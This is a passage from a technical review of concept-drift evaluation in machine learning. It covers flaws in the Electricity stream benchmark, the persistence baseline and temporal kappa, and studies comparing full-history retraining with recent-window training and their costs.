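The constant values are probably not all measurements. The common file's name refers to a processing step that fills in missing values, and the version without missing values has 17,760 fewer records. That is 370 days of data, close to the 360 days before the market opened. Part of the best-documented drift in this stream may therefore be a switch from placeholders to real numbers. A detector that compares inputs should easily detect the switch, but the switch itself would not affect a classifier that did not use the three constant columns.

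*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) tests detectors using 2 May as a known moment of drift. However, *AIBL* (2026) notes that the stream has no markers for true drift, and *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) incorrectly dates the market expansion to 1996.

### A repeated day and scrambled dates

The file has 45,312 records, 48 more than the number of half hours in the 943 days from 7 May 1996 to 5 December 1998. *Real World Data Sets are Messy*, an analysis of the common file, traces the extra records to a day in early May 1997 that appears twice, with identical demand figures. Counting rows from the start gives the date as 4 May, two days after the market opened.

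The 48 repeated records hardly affect an accuracy score, but they make the weekday wrong in every later record, because the day-of-week column counts the repeated day as a new one. Saturday and Sunday are numbered 6 and 7 before the error and 7 and 1 after it. The demand data support this. Over all seven days together, demand before the repeat matches demand after it most closely when the day numbers are shifted by one. A classifier trained to predict weekend prices on days 6 and 7 would now predict them for Fridays and Saturdays. This is real drift for the classifier, although a clerical error caused it. The error affects more than 60% of the stream and begins almost exactly when the market changed.

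The date column has errors too. On 27 days in 1997 and 1998, the day and month are swapped, so 12 October 1997 appears as 10 December, and 30 August 1998 appears as day 8 of month 30. The column also stores dates as numbers such as 971012, which leaves a wide gap between December and January. A decision tree that splits on the date to separate old records from new ones would put some records on the wrong side. The analysis recommends deleting the repeated rows and ignoring the date and the day of the week. It checked only the demand in New South Wales, so other columns may also have errors.

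### Copying the last label

Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, tested the persistence baseline, which copies the last label. It uses none of the inputs and was right 85.3% of the time. If the labels were independent, two in a row would agree with probability

0.575² + 0.425² = 0.51

so the rule would be right on only 51% of records. Always predicting DOWN gives 57.5%.

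The labels are far from independent because prices follow the daily rhythm of consumption. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013) found in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* that DOWN follows DOWN with probability 0.87 and UP follows UP with probability 0.83. An average run of DOWN therefore lasts almost four hours and an average run of UP about three. The label switches about seven times a day, so the persistence baseline makes about seven mistakes in 48 predictions, one at each switch.

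Žliobaitė then ran adaptive classifiers from MOA on the same data. Only two of them beat the baseline:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging (ensemble of trees with ADWIN) | 88.6% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding Option Tree | 86.7% |
| Persistence baseline | 85.3% |
| Single classifier with the detector EDDM | 84.9% |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 83.6% |
| Single classifier with the detector DDM | 82.7% |
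| Naive Bayes, never forgetting | 74.2% |
| Accuracy Weighted Ensemble | 71.1% |
| Always DOWN | 57.5% |

In a later survey, Žliobaitė and Bifet's group found that only 6 of 18 accuracies reported for new methods exceeded 85.3%, and the highest of these was measured on a subset of the data.

Without the persistence row, the table would look like good evidence for forgetting old data. Naive Bayes, which weights all past data equally, gains more than eight points when a detector resets it.

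### Why random alarms raise accuracy

To find out whether such gains require a working detector, Žliobaitė replaced the detector with random alarms. After each record, an alarm went off with probability ρ, and at each alarm the classifier discarded everything it had learned. The classifier ignored the inputs and predicted the more common label among those it had seen since the last alarm. Its accuracy was 58% with no alarms (ρ = 0) and rose with ρ, reaching 85% with an alarm after every record.

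A typical day shows how this happens. Suppose it has 28 DOWN labels and 20 UP labels, with seven switches between them.

1. Without alarms, the classifier counts labels from the whole history. DOWN is the more common, so it predicts DOWN all day and is right on 28 of 48 records, or 58%.
2. Suppose an alarm goes off during a run of UP. The next label is probably UP, so the classifier starts predicting UP and is right until the run ends.
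3. When the run ends, the classifier keeps predicting UP until the new DOWN labels outnumber the UP labels since the alarm. More frequent alarms leave fewer old labels to outvote, so it corrects itself sooner.
4. With an alarm after every record, it knows only one label and repeats it. It is wrong only at the seven switches, so it is right on 41 of 48 records, or 85%.

The alarms are unrelated to changes in the market. If the labels were independent, the classifier would still predict DOWN and score 58% with no alarms, and alarms would lower its accuracy towards 51%. Žliobaitė's note instead gives 51% for independent labels at every alarm rate.

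A classifier that uses the inputs benefits in the same way, because restarting shifts its predictions towards the label of the current run. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds of each label in its training data by the evidence from the inputs. Suppose a record's inputs are twice as likely under UP as under DOWN. Over the full history, the odds of UP are 42.5 to 57.5, or 0.74, so the evidence raises them to 1.48 and the classifier predicts UP. If the classifier restarted ten records ago and nine of those were DOWN, the evidence raises the odds from 1/9 to only 0.22, and it predicts DOWN.

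Žliobaitė and Bifet's group confirmed this with naive Bayes, which restarted at random but at most once every 30 records. They ran it on three arrangements of the data:

| Arrangement | What it preserves | Effect of more random alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | Label runs and any drift | Accuracy rises |
| Records shuffled within each class | Label runs, but the inputs of each class no longer drift | Accuracy rises |
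| All records shuffled | Neither | Accuracy falls |

The middle row matters most because false alarms still help there, even though the inputs typical of UP and of DOWN stay the same throughout.

A run of equal labels could itself be considered a kind of drift, since the proportion of UP changes from hour to hour and a short memory tracks the change. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* distinguishes two kinds of dependence between neighbouring examples. They may share a background condition, as when many people are eating because it is lunchtime, or each value may develop from the one before, as in a time series. The paper classes electricity prices as a time series and argues that detecting change in time series requires very different methods from detecting drift among independent examples. If the runs do count as drift, copying the last label tracks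 it very well, and a more complicated method is worth using only if it does better.

The runs also violate an assumption of DDM and ADWIN, which track a classifier's errors and treat them as independent. A classifier that always predicts DOWN, for example, is wrong on every record in a run of UP, so its errors come in runs too. Žliobaitė and Bifet's group proved that dependent labels lead to dependent errors except in special cases, such as when the classifier errs equally often on both classes. They found that this has little practical effect on the tests when a test uses at least 50 records.

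### Thinning the stream

Kuncheva and Žliobaitė tried to break up the label runs by keeping only every second, fourth, seventh or tenth record. They then trained a nearest-mean classifier on sliding windows of different lengths. The table gives its error rates and those of Resize, their rule for setting the window length automatically.

| Window, in records | Half kept (1 hour apart) | A quarter kept (2 hours) | A seventh kept (3.5 hours) | A tenth kept (5 hours) |
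|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.7% | 29.0% | 38.9% | 44.3% |
| 5 | 27.1% | 32.4% | 41.0% | 37.0% |
| 20 | 33.3% | 34.0% | 37.1% | 38.1% |
| 100 | 34.8% | 34.8% | 35.3% | 36.2% |
| Resize | 30.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 38.1% |

The shortest window is by far the best with half of the records, but with a tenth of them, the window of 100 beats the window of 1 by eight points.

With a window of 1, the classifier is trained on only one record and has to repeat its label. The top row is therefore the persistence baseline for labels of increasing age. Copying a label is right 85.3% of the time when the label is half an hour old, 79.3% after an hour, 71.0% after two hours and 55.7% after five hours, by which point always predicting DOWN is more accurate.

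The results for the window of 100 hardly change across the table, although the window covers about four days when the records are an hour apart and three weeks when they are five hours apart. Its classifier has to rely on how the day, the time and the demand relate to the label. This relationship is much weaker evidence than a fresh label, but it does not become outdated within hours. Although the market was the same in both cases, an analyst who saw only the column for half of the records might conclude that the stream drifts so fast that a single record is the best training set, while the column for a tenth of the records would suggest slow drift.

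In each column of this table, at least one fixed window had a significantly lower error rate than Resize, but no fixed window did well throughout. Across four kinds of classifier and all four thinned versions, Resize won more comparisons than it lost against each of the six fixed window lengths.

The experiment also included DDM and ADWIN, but neither raised an alarm on any of the four versions, so their training sets grew to the full history. Their results were identical, and worse than those of Resize and the fixed windows. If they were worse even than the window of 1 on the thinnest data, the full-history model misclassified more than 44% of records, and always predicting DOWN would have been more accurate.

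One likely reason for the lack of a drift alarm is that the classifier was poor throughout, with an error rate always above a third, which left little room for a jump. The three inputs also leave out Victoria, so the market's opening could affect the classifier only through the New South Wales labels.

On the thinnest data, where copying labels no longer helps, a window of three weeks still did better than the whole history. This is the best evidence on this stream that old records do harm. The seasons are a plausible cause. The label compares the price with the last 24 hours, while the demand column gives an absolute level, so the same demand may go with high prices on a mild day and low prices during a cold week. A model trained on every season learns an average of these relationships, as in the pooled examples earlier. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, and the nearest-mean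 classifier is a weak learner. A flexible model with the date or the recent average demand as an input might use the old records successfully.

### Accuracy relative to persistence

The simplest remedy is to report the persistence baseline beside every result. Žliobaitė and Bifet's group suggest comparing persistence with the majority-class rule on about 100 records before choosing a method. If persistence does clearly better, the labels depend on each other.

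Their temporal kappa statistic builds the comparison into the score:

temporal kappa = (p − p_per) / (1 − p_per)

where p is the classifier's accuracy and p_per that of the persistence baseline. A perfect classifier scores 1, one that is exactly as good as persistence scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The older kappa statistic has the same form but compares p with the accuracy of random guesses that use each label as often as the classifier does. The table applies both to Žliobaitė's accuracies. For the ordinary kappa of the three learning methods, it assumes that the classifier predicts UP and DOWN as often as they occur.

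| Method | Accuracy | Ordinary kappa | Temporal kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraging Bagging | 88.6% | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Persistence baseline | 85.3% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | 83.6% | 0.66 | −0.12 |
| Naive Bayes | 74.2% | 0.47 | −0.76 |

The Hoeffding Adaptive Tree, for example, has a temporal kappa of (0.836 − 0.853)/0.147 = −0.12. This means it made 12% more mistakes than a rule that uses no inputs, even though its ordinary kappa is respectable. Leveraging Bagging made 22% fewer mistakes than the same rule.

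Temporal kappa can mislead when one label is rare. In an ozone data set, 97% of days are normal and persistence is right 95% of the time. A rule that calls every day normal then has a temporal kappa of (0.97 − 0.95)/0.05 = 0.4, although it has learned nothing. Žliobaitė and Bifet's group therefore recommend a combined measure, the square root of the product of the two kappas, which is zero if either is zero or negative. Bifet and colleagues used the name "kappa plus" for temporal kappa in 2013, but the 2014 paper uses the same symbol for the combined measure, so readers need to check which one a paper means. According to MOA's *temporal dependency in classification*, the software includes both the persistence baseline and temporal kappa.

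A classifier can also use the last label openly. Žliobaitė and Bifet's group tried two ways. One adds the most recent labels to the inputs. The other multiplies the classifier's probability for each label by

P(label given the last label) / P(label)

If the last label was DOWN, this factor is 0.13/0.42 = 0.31 for UP and 0.87/0.58 = 1.5 for DOWN. If the classifier gives UP a probability of 60%, the adjusted probability of DOWN is 76%. The adjusted prediction is UP only if the classifier gives UP a probability of at least 83%.

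Both ways greatly improved the ordinary classifiers on the electricity data, including naive Bayes and the Hoeffding tree, neither of which has a forgetting mechanism. Most ended up close to the persistence baseline or slightly above it. A model trained on the full history can therefore close much of its accuracy gap with short-memory methods if it is given one more input.

### Labels that arrive late

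A second remedy is to delay the labels. *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts*, by Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues, argues that in some problems it is unrealistic to assume each label arrives right after the prediction, and recommends delaying the labels or providing only some of them. The actual electricity price is known almost at once, so here a delay represents a forecast further ahead. A factory deciding at noon whether to run its machines at 5 p.m. gets little help from the 11:30 a.m. label. Based on the figures from the thinned data, a five-hour delay would remove the advantage of copying.

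The length of the delay matters because the correlation between labels peaks again every 48 records, following the daily cycle of consumption. With a delay of exactly one day, the newest available label comes from the same time yesterday and is more informative than one from the middle of the night. The appropriate baseline would then be to predict the label from the same time yesterday.

*Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams* (Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues, 2026) compares classical stream learners with tabular foundation models at different label delays. The foundation models predict from labelled rows without retraining. All the learners lost accuracy when labels came late. The strongest foundation model, using only the most recent labelled rows, had the highest average accuracy across the tested streams at every delay.

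Their results without a delay include the clearest improvement so far on the persistence baseline for electricity. Some stream learners fell below the baseline, but two foundation models scored well above it, with a temporal kappa about twice that of the best ensemble. The version of the stream used in these tests has eight inputs, the same number as the common file with its price column. A model could use recent rows with both prices and labels to infer roughly where the boundary between high and low prices currently lies. If the models succeed this way, they are tracking real drift, though it is caused by the daily movement of the average price rather than the opening of the market.

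### What a good score can show

Almeida and colleagues put the frozen model, full-history learning, random alarms and a real detector side by side, with Hoeffding trees as the learner:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tree trained on the first tenth of the stream, then frozen | 43.5% |
| Tree that keeps learning and never forgets | 79.2% |
| Tree that restarts at random, after 1% of records | 83.2% |
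| Persistence baseline | 85.33% |
| Tree with DDM | 85.41% |
| Leveraging Bagging with ADWIN | 89.80% |
| Leveraging Bagging with random alarms | 89.96% |

The frozen tree scored about as badly as a rule that always predicts UP, so the early records alone are not enough to predict the later ones well. The tree that never forgets recovered most of the loss. Almeida and colleagues take this as a sign that either the drift mainly brings inputs from new regions, which agrees with Webb and colleagues' measurements, or the relationship between inputs and labels changes only slightly or slowly.

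The tree that restarts at random scored four points higher than the tree that never forgets. This gain is not good evidence that adapting to drift helps, because random restarts also helped on the shuffled data, where the inputs of each class do not drift. DDM added two more points and finished 0.08 points above persistence. Leveraging Bagging is a better classifier than persistence, but its detector gave it no advantage here, because it did just as well with random alarms.

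An earlier paper, *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012), reports accuracies of 86% and 88% for two classifiers on this stream. Accuracy was highest when the detector was set to raise a false alarm every 100 records on average, or about once every two days. At that setting, the detector would raise about 450 alarms over the whole stream even if nothing changed. The paper leaves open whether the detector found abrupt changes or an accumulation of gradual drift. Žliobaitė's experiment suggests that frequent restarts alone might explain part of the gain.

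A score above 85.3% therefore shows that a method has learned something beyond the last label. To show that its drift detector helps, the method must also outscore a copy of itself whose alarms are random but equally frequent. A low score for full-history retraining is not enough to show that the old records are wrong. A fairer comparison would test whether training on a recent window still outscores full-history retraining when every model receives the last label as an input, or when the labels are delayed for all of them.

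## Experiments that compare all history with recent data

A fair comparison of training on all history with training on recent data uses the same learner and gives both models the same labels at the same times. Gower-Winter and colleagues ran such a comparison on the electricity stream and ten others, as part of their argument against drift detectors.

### Random forests on eleven streams

The experiments compared three ways of training random forests, all with a standard software library's default settings. A frozen forest was trained only on the first 100 examples. A latest-block forest was retrained after every 50 examples, using only those 50. A full-history forest was retrained at the same times on every example so far. Three of the larger streams used longer blocks to save computing time. Each block was used to test the forests before any of them trained on it, and the score is the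 average accuracy over the whole stream.

| Stream | Examples | Inputs | Block | Frozen | Latest block | Full history | Full history minus latest block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoga | 3,300 | 426 | 50 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 79.0% | +16.1 |
| NOAA Weather | 18,159 | 8 | 50 | 72.8% | 72.1% | 79.1% | +7.0 |
| MIRS | 4,260 | 3,600 | 50 | 69.7% | 73.9% | 78.9% | +5.0 |
| Ozone | 2,534 | 72 | 50 | 92.3% | 91.6% | 92.6% | +1.0 |
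| Rialto | 82,250 | 27 | 50 | 14.2% | 80.3% | 81.3% | +1.0 |
| Forest Covertype | 581,012 | 54 | 5,000 | 67.3% | 78.1% | 78.7% | +0.6 |
| Keystroke | 1,600 | 10 | 50 | 51.9% | 81.7% | 82.3% | +0.6 |
| Luxembourg | 1,901 | 30 | 50 | 91.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% | +0.4 |
| Insects, incremental drift | 57,018 | 33 | 500 | 19.3% | 58.4% | 55.0% | −3.4 |
| Electricity | 45,312 | 8 | 50 | 62.6% | 81.9% | 78.2% | −3.7 |
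| Insects, abrupt drift | 52,848 | 33 | 500 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 63.2% | −6.6 |

Forests trained on the full history beat those trained on the latest block on eight of the eleven streams. On five of those eight the margin was one point or less, and on Ozone even the better forest scored only 0.3 points above a rule that always predicts the more common class. The latest block won on electricity and on both insect streams. Scoring the forests by kappa, or training each on a first block of data before the test begins, does not change the winners.

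Training on the full history also beat the frozen forest on every stream, as expected, since the frozen forest had only 100 examples. On NOAA Weather and Ozone, however, the frozen forest, trained on 100 examples from the start of the stream, beat the latest-block forest, trained on the newest 50. On those two streams, the small size of the blocks probably did more harm than the age of the data.

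On the electricity data, both forests did worse than the persistence baseline, which scored 84.8%. But that baseline uses a label half an hour old, while the forests are updated only after each block of 50 is complete, which takes about a day. A block covers roughly the 24 hours of prices that define the label, so the forest trained on the latest block can learn the current threshold between high and low prices, which is less clear in the full history.

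The delay matters for online learners too. Adaptive Random Forest, which has a drift detector for every tree, scored 88.3% on the electricity stream when it learned from each label immediately and 81.1% when it had to learn in blocks. Gower-Winter and colleagues imposed the same delay on a second online forest, which has no detector. With this delay, either the latest-block forest or the full-history forest beat both online forests on every stream.

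### Very short windows and very long ones

The latest-block and full-history forests differ in the amount of training data as well as its age. At the end of the Yoga dataset, the latest-block forest trains on 50 examples with 426 inputs each, and the full-history forest trains on about 3,250. A better result for full history there shows that 50 examples are too few, but a window of 500 or 1,000 might have done better than either.

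The clearest hint of this comes from Rialto, which has ten classes, so a block of 50 holds about five examples of each. The forest trained on those 50 still came within a point of one trained on an average of 41,000. If recent examples are that much more useful than old ones, a window of a few thousand could well have beaten both, but the study did not test one. The blocks in the insect streams were ten times longer, so sampling error hid less of the harm from old data.

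In *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining*, Poenaru-Olaru, Sallou and colleagues (2025) trained random forests to predict disk failures at the storage company Backblaze and computing-job failures at Alibaba and Google. They split each data set in half by time, trained on the first half and then retrained at regular intervals. The sliding window, which held only the most recent data, stayed as long as the first half.

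| Data | Records | Share of failures | Retraining | Window | Full history by the end | Better AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backblaze disks | 7 million | 0.05% | monthly | 6 months | 11 months | no difference |
| Alibaba jobs | 701,000 | 34.5% | weekly | 4 weeks | 7 weeks | window, by 1% |
| Google jobs | 625,000 | 1.5% | daily | 2 weeks | almost 4 weeks | full history, by at most 1.5% |

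These differences are small partly because the window always contains more than half of the full history. Retraining itself mattered more. On the Alibaba data, a model that was never retrained because its drift detector was faulty had an AUC at least 4% below the others.

The full history may have helped on the Google data because the record is short, and two weeks of jobs may be too few to learn from, as Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suggest. Another possible reason is that the Google failure rate was erratic. In an earlier study of the same three sources, *On the Model Update Strategies for Supervised Learning in AIOps Solutions*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the share of Google jobs that failed moved between 0.5% and 3% from day to day. The rate could differ sharply between neighbouring days and be nearly the same on days almost four weeks apart. If conditions jump back and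 forth like this, yesterday is not a much better guide to tomorrow than a day three weeks ago, and a longer history covers more of the conditions to come. However, the Alibaba failure rate also fluctuated without a clear pattern, and there the window did slightly better.

### Medical records, with sample size held constant

These experiments don't separate the effect of having more data from the effect of having older data. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) separates them by adding a third training set, a random sample of the full history with as many records as the recent window. If a model trained on this sample does as well as one trained on the window but worse than one trained on the full history, the full history helps because it is larger. If the model trained on the window does better than the one trained on the sample, recent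 records are more useful than old ones.

The experiments used eight data sets, mostly to predict whether patients would die or survive. The window of recent data covered the latest four periods, which were months for COVID-19 and years for the other data sets. The models were logistic regressions, except on chest X-rays, which needed a neural network. Each model was trained at a simulated date, then tested on that period and every later one to show how its performance changed over time.

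| Data | Window compared with full history | Sample of the history, same size as the window |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, US, 941,140 patients | Window better at every age of the model | As good as the full history |
| COVID-19 deaths, Pennsylvania, 35,293 patients | Full history better | Worse than the full history |
| Intensive care, liver transplant candidates, chest X-rays | Equal or slightly better at first, worse later | About as good as the window |
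| Breast and lung cancer survival | Equal at first, clearly worse after 8 to 22 years | Better than the window over those years |
| Colon cancer survival | Little difference | Little difference |

On the national COVID-19 data, logistic regression did as well when trained on a sample of the history as on all of it, so more old data would not help. Because the epidemic changed from month to month, only newer data could improve the model. The Pennsylvania data came from the same epidemic but included only 1,516 deaths, so the model needed every record. Whether recent data or the full history worked better therefore depended on the number of patients.

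The cancer results have a different cause, since a sample of the full history beat a recent window of the same size. US cancer registries introduced a set of codes for how far a tumour had spread in 1988 and removed it in 2003. A model trained only on years with these codes relied on them, and its AUC for lung cancer dropped when they disappeared. A model trained on the full history had also learned to predict survival without them. The records from before 1988 were outdated for fifteen years and then became useful again, which no one could have inferred from the data of the 1990s.

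How long a model stays in use also affects the choice. In intensive care, training on a recent window worked at least as well as training on the full history when the model was tested straight after training, but the full history worked better when the model stayed in use for several years. A hospital that retrains every year could reasonably choose differently from one that keeps a model for a decade, even with the same data.

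### Keeping only the old data that still fit

An analyst can also keep some of the old data. Yarabolu, Waghmare and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Approach to Covariate and Concept Drift Management*, argue that discarding drifted data wastes useful context. Their method divides the stream into segments, removes those that conflict with the latest one, and gives priority to the remaining batches whose inputs resemble the current ones.

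The method finds contradictions by comparing gradients, which describe how training on each segment would change a neural network's parameters. It keeps an old segment only if the product of its gradient and the latest segment's gradient is positive and the difference between them is small. In the simplest case, a segment's gradient is the average of (predicted probability − label). Suppose a half-trained spam filter gives every message with the word "prize" a spam probability of 0.5. In the latest segment, 20% of such messages are spam, so the gradient is 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, which lowers the probability. An old segment in which 60% were spam has a gradient of −0.1, which raises it. The product of the two gradients is negative, so the method drops the old segment. Another old segment, with 25% spam, has a gradient of +0.25. The product is positive and the gradients differ by only 0.05, so the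 method keeps it.

Yarabolu and colleagues compared this selection with a network trained on all segments and one trained on the latest segment only, and scored each on the last segment of the stream:

| Data | All segments | Latest segment | Selected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 80.0% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Forest Covertype | 64.2% | 59.8% | 68.9% |
| Spam | 97.0% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| Random RBF (artificial) | 82.1% | 67.9% | 83.9% |
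| Electricity | 69.4% | 70.9% | 83.3% |
| Usenet 2 | 70.1% | 74.5% | 87.9% |
| Usenet 1 | 57.6% | 75.2% | 90.4% |
| SEA (artificial) | 84.9% | 86.4% | 89.9% |
| Hyperplane (artificial) | 84.3% | 89.3% | 92.4% |
| Sine (artificial) | 44.9% | 89.9% | 95.5% |
| Covcon (artificial) | 56.1% | 94.1% | 98.8% |
| Covcon, 5 million examples | 40.1% | 90.4% | 96.8% |

Here, models trained on the latest segment beat those trained on the full history on eight of twelve data sets, the reverse of the result with random forests. Five of those eight are artificial streams, built to contain drift that makes old labels wrong. Their segments were also much longer than 50 examples, usually around 2,000.

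Selected data beat both alternatives on eleven of the twelve datasets. The paper describes its method as more accurate than every baseline, but training on all the data was better by 2.2 points on Weather. The test that removes contradictory segments matters most under real drift. When Yarabolu and colleagues chose data by the similarity of inputs alone, accuracy on Sine fell to 27.4%, well below chance for two classes, because old examples can look like current ones and have the opposite label.

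The method needs enough recent labels to judge the old segments. With very few, refitting even a small model to new data can make it less accurate. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, developed a risk score from 14 answers in a 2015 survey of US students and updated it with small samples from later surveys. About one student in ten reported an attempt, so a sample of 250 contains about 25 cases. Refitting the whole model on 250 records lowered its AUC by 0.036 to 0.043. Recalibration, which kept the old model and shifted all its risks by a single estimated amount, did better than refitting in all 50 repetitions.

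They did not test pooling the old and new records, but it probably would not have corrected the overall level of risk. Added to the roughly 12,600 records from 2015, the 250 new ones would have had only about 2% of the weight.

### What retraining costs

Full-history retraining takes more computation as the stream grows. On Rialto, the latest-block forest processes each of the 82,250 examples about once, while the full-history forest, which retrains every 50 examples, processes about 68 million in total. The gap is much smaller when retraining is less frequent. In the Alibaba experiment, the full-history model trained on a total of 22 weeks of data (4 + 5 + 6 + 7) and the window model on 16, or 27% less. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues measured almost 25% lower training energy for the window model.

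They recommend the window for this reason, but the energy savings are tiny in absolute terms. On the Google data, the full history used at most 222 kilojoules more than the window over two weeks, about what a 60-watt light bulb uses in an hour. For a single model, a gain of up to 1.5% in AUC could easily justify the extra energy. The savings matter more for a company that maintains thousands of models or whose models take days to train.

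Choosing data carefully does not always save much computing time. On the version of Covcon with 5 million examples, training on everything took 800 seconds and training on the latest segment took 30 seconds. Selecting data took 731 seconds because the selection begins by training a forest on the entire history.

One can compare training time with accuracy by expressing both in the same unit. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis give an example in which a second of training counts as much as 30 wrong predictions. At that rate, the 103 extra seconds it took to train on all of Forest Covertype count as much as about 3,100 wrong predictions. The resulting model made 4.4 fewer wrong predictions per 100 than the one trained on the latest segment, so it would make up for the extra training time after about 70,000 predictions.

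Retraining less often usually saves more computing than shortening the window. At Perth Children's Hospital, Williams and colleagues tried nine retraining intervals. Over five years, the average error of the bed forecast was 2.57 beds a day with weekly retraining, 2.73 with monthly, 4.08 with yearly and 7.69 with none. The difference between weekly and monthly was not statistically significant, and monthly retraining needed a quarter of the computing. One retraining took about five minutes on four high-end graphics processors. At the general hospital, they found that quarterly retraining had no advantage over half-yearly. The AUC was 0.892 with quarterly retraining and 0.893 with half-yearly.

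Retraining only when a detector signals drift has had mixed results. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025), malware classifiers retrained this way were about as accurate as ones retrained at every interval, and both were much more accurate than classifiers that were never retrained. Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, report that this approach required training about 40% fewer models and stayed within 0.5% of the accuracy of regular retraining. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues tested three detectors. One cut energy use on the Alibaba data by about 40%, but on the Google data that detector and a second one raised so many alarms that they used more energy than daily retraining. The third never raised an alarm on the Alibaba data.

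### Why the results differ

Three streams appear both in the random-forest study and in the one by Yarabolu and colleagues: weather, forest cover and electricity. Although the two studies used different learners and very different block lengths, in both of them training on the full history worked better for weather and forest cover, and training on recent data worked better for electricity. This suggests that much of the disagreement between studies comes from the choice of streams.

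The kind of drift explains the extreme results. Full-history training fails badly on Sine and Covcon, where old labels contradict new ones over much of the input space. It loses a point or two on SEA, where only a narrow band of inputs changes. With the cancer codes, conditions vary but come back, so old data help the model handle the next change.

In the cases in between, the result often depends on sample size. Training on recent data alone can work better once the window holds enough examples, and that number depends on the model. A logistic regression with few inputs needs relatively few examples to approach its best performance, as in the national COVID-19 data, and after that it gains more from newer records than from additional ones. A forest with hundreds or thousands of inputs, as on Yoga and MIRS, keeps improving as the data accumulate.

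Model class is the least certain of these explanations, because no study here varied it together with the training regime across a range of window lengths. Zhou and colleagues found that boosted trees and neural networks beat logistic regression on fresh data, but fell behind it after about four years for colon and lung cancer and about seven months for the national COVID-19 data. This shows that flexible models can degrade faster, but not which training data suit them.

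The choice of measure may also favour training on the full history. Pooling old and new data averages their outcome rates, which can make a model's probabilities less accurate without lowering its AUC. Poenaru-Olaru et al. and Zhou et al. compared regimes mainly by AUC, so their results don't show which regime gives better probabilities.

An experiment on a real stream can show that one training set led to better predictions, but attributing the difference to drift is still an inference.

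### Testing both on the newest labelled period

Analysts can settle whether to train on all history or only recent data by experimenting on their own stream. Hornung and colleagues say that test data should reflect the new observations the model will be used on. For a model that will be in use for a month, that means testing on the most recent month of labeled data.

1. Set aside the newest labelled period, about as long as the model will stay in use.
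2. Train the same learner on everything before that period, and again on two or three windows of different lengths that end at the same point. Tune each version using earlier data only. Keep the current model as another candidate, with and without recalibration.
3. Score all of them on the period set aside, using the measure that matters in practice, and include the persistence baseline.
4. Repeat the comparison with several earlier periods as the test, since a single month may be unusual.
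5. Retrain the winner with the newest period included.

Models should be compared on scores from the same period. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a frozen fraud model's F1 fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods, while the best retrained model's fell from 0.30 to 0.22. Comparing the retrained model's last score with the frozen model's first would wrongly suggest that retraining hurt performance, although it helped in every period.

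Small differences in accuracy between two models may be due to chance. Only the records that exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. Suppose the test period has 2,000 records, the full-history model alone is right on 95 of them, and the windowed model alone is right on 65. The full-history model leads by 30/2,000 = 1.5 points. If the records are independent, the standard error is about √(95 + 65)/2,000 = 0.6 points, so the lead is probably real. If the counts were 85 and 75, the lead would be 0.5 points, small enough to be due to chance, and the analyst could choose the model that needs fewer resources. If errors come in runs, it is safer to compare the models by day or week and count how often each one wins.

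Outcomes can take time to become known, so the newest labelled period may be older than it seems. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) simulates a lender that predicts the outcome of loans issued in 2015 with a model trained on loans from 2012 to 2014. At the start of 2015, a real lender would not yet know how most of the 2014 loans would end. It would have to test on older loans, and the training window that performed best on them might already be out of date.

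An abrupt change during the test period causes a similar problem, because every candidate is outdated after it. The analyst can move the start of the test period to some time after the change, so that each candidate trains on the first new examples and is tested on the rest. With 600 new examples, for instance, 300 could go to training and 300 to testing. Testing on 300 examples is enough to reveal a large difference between the models, but a difference of two or three percentage points could still be chance.
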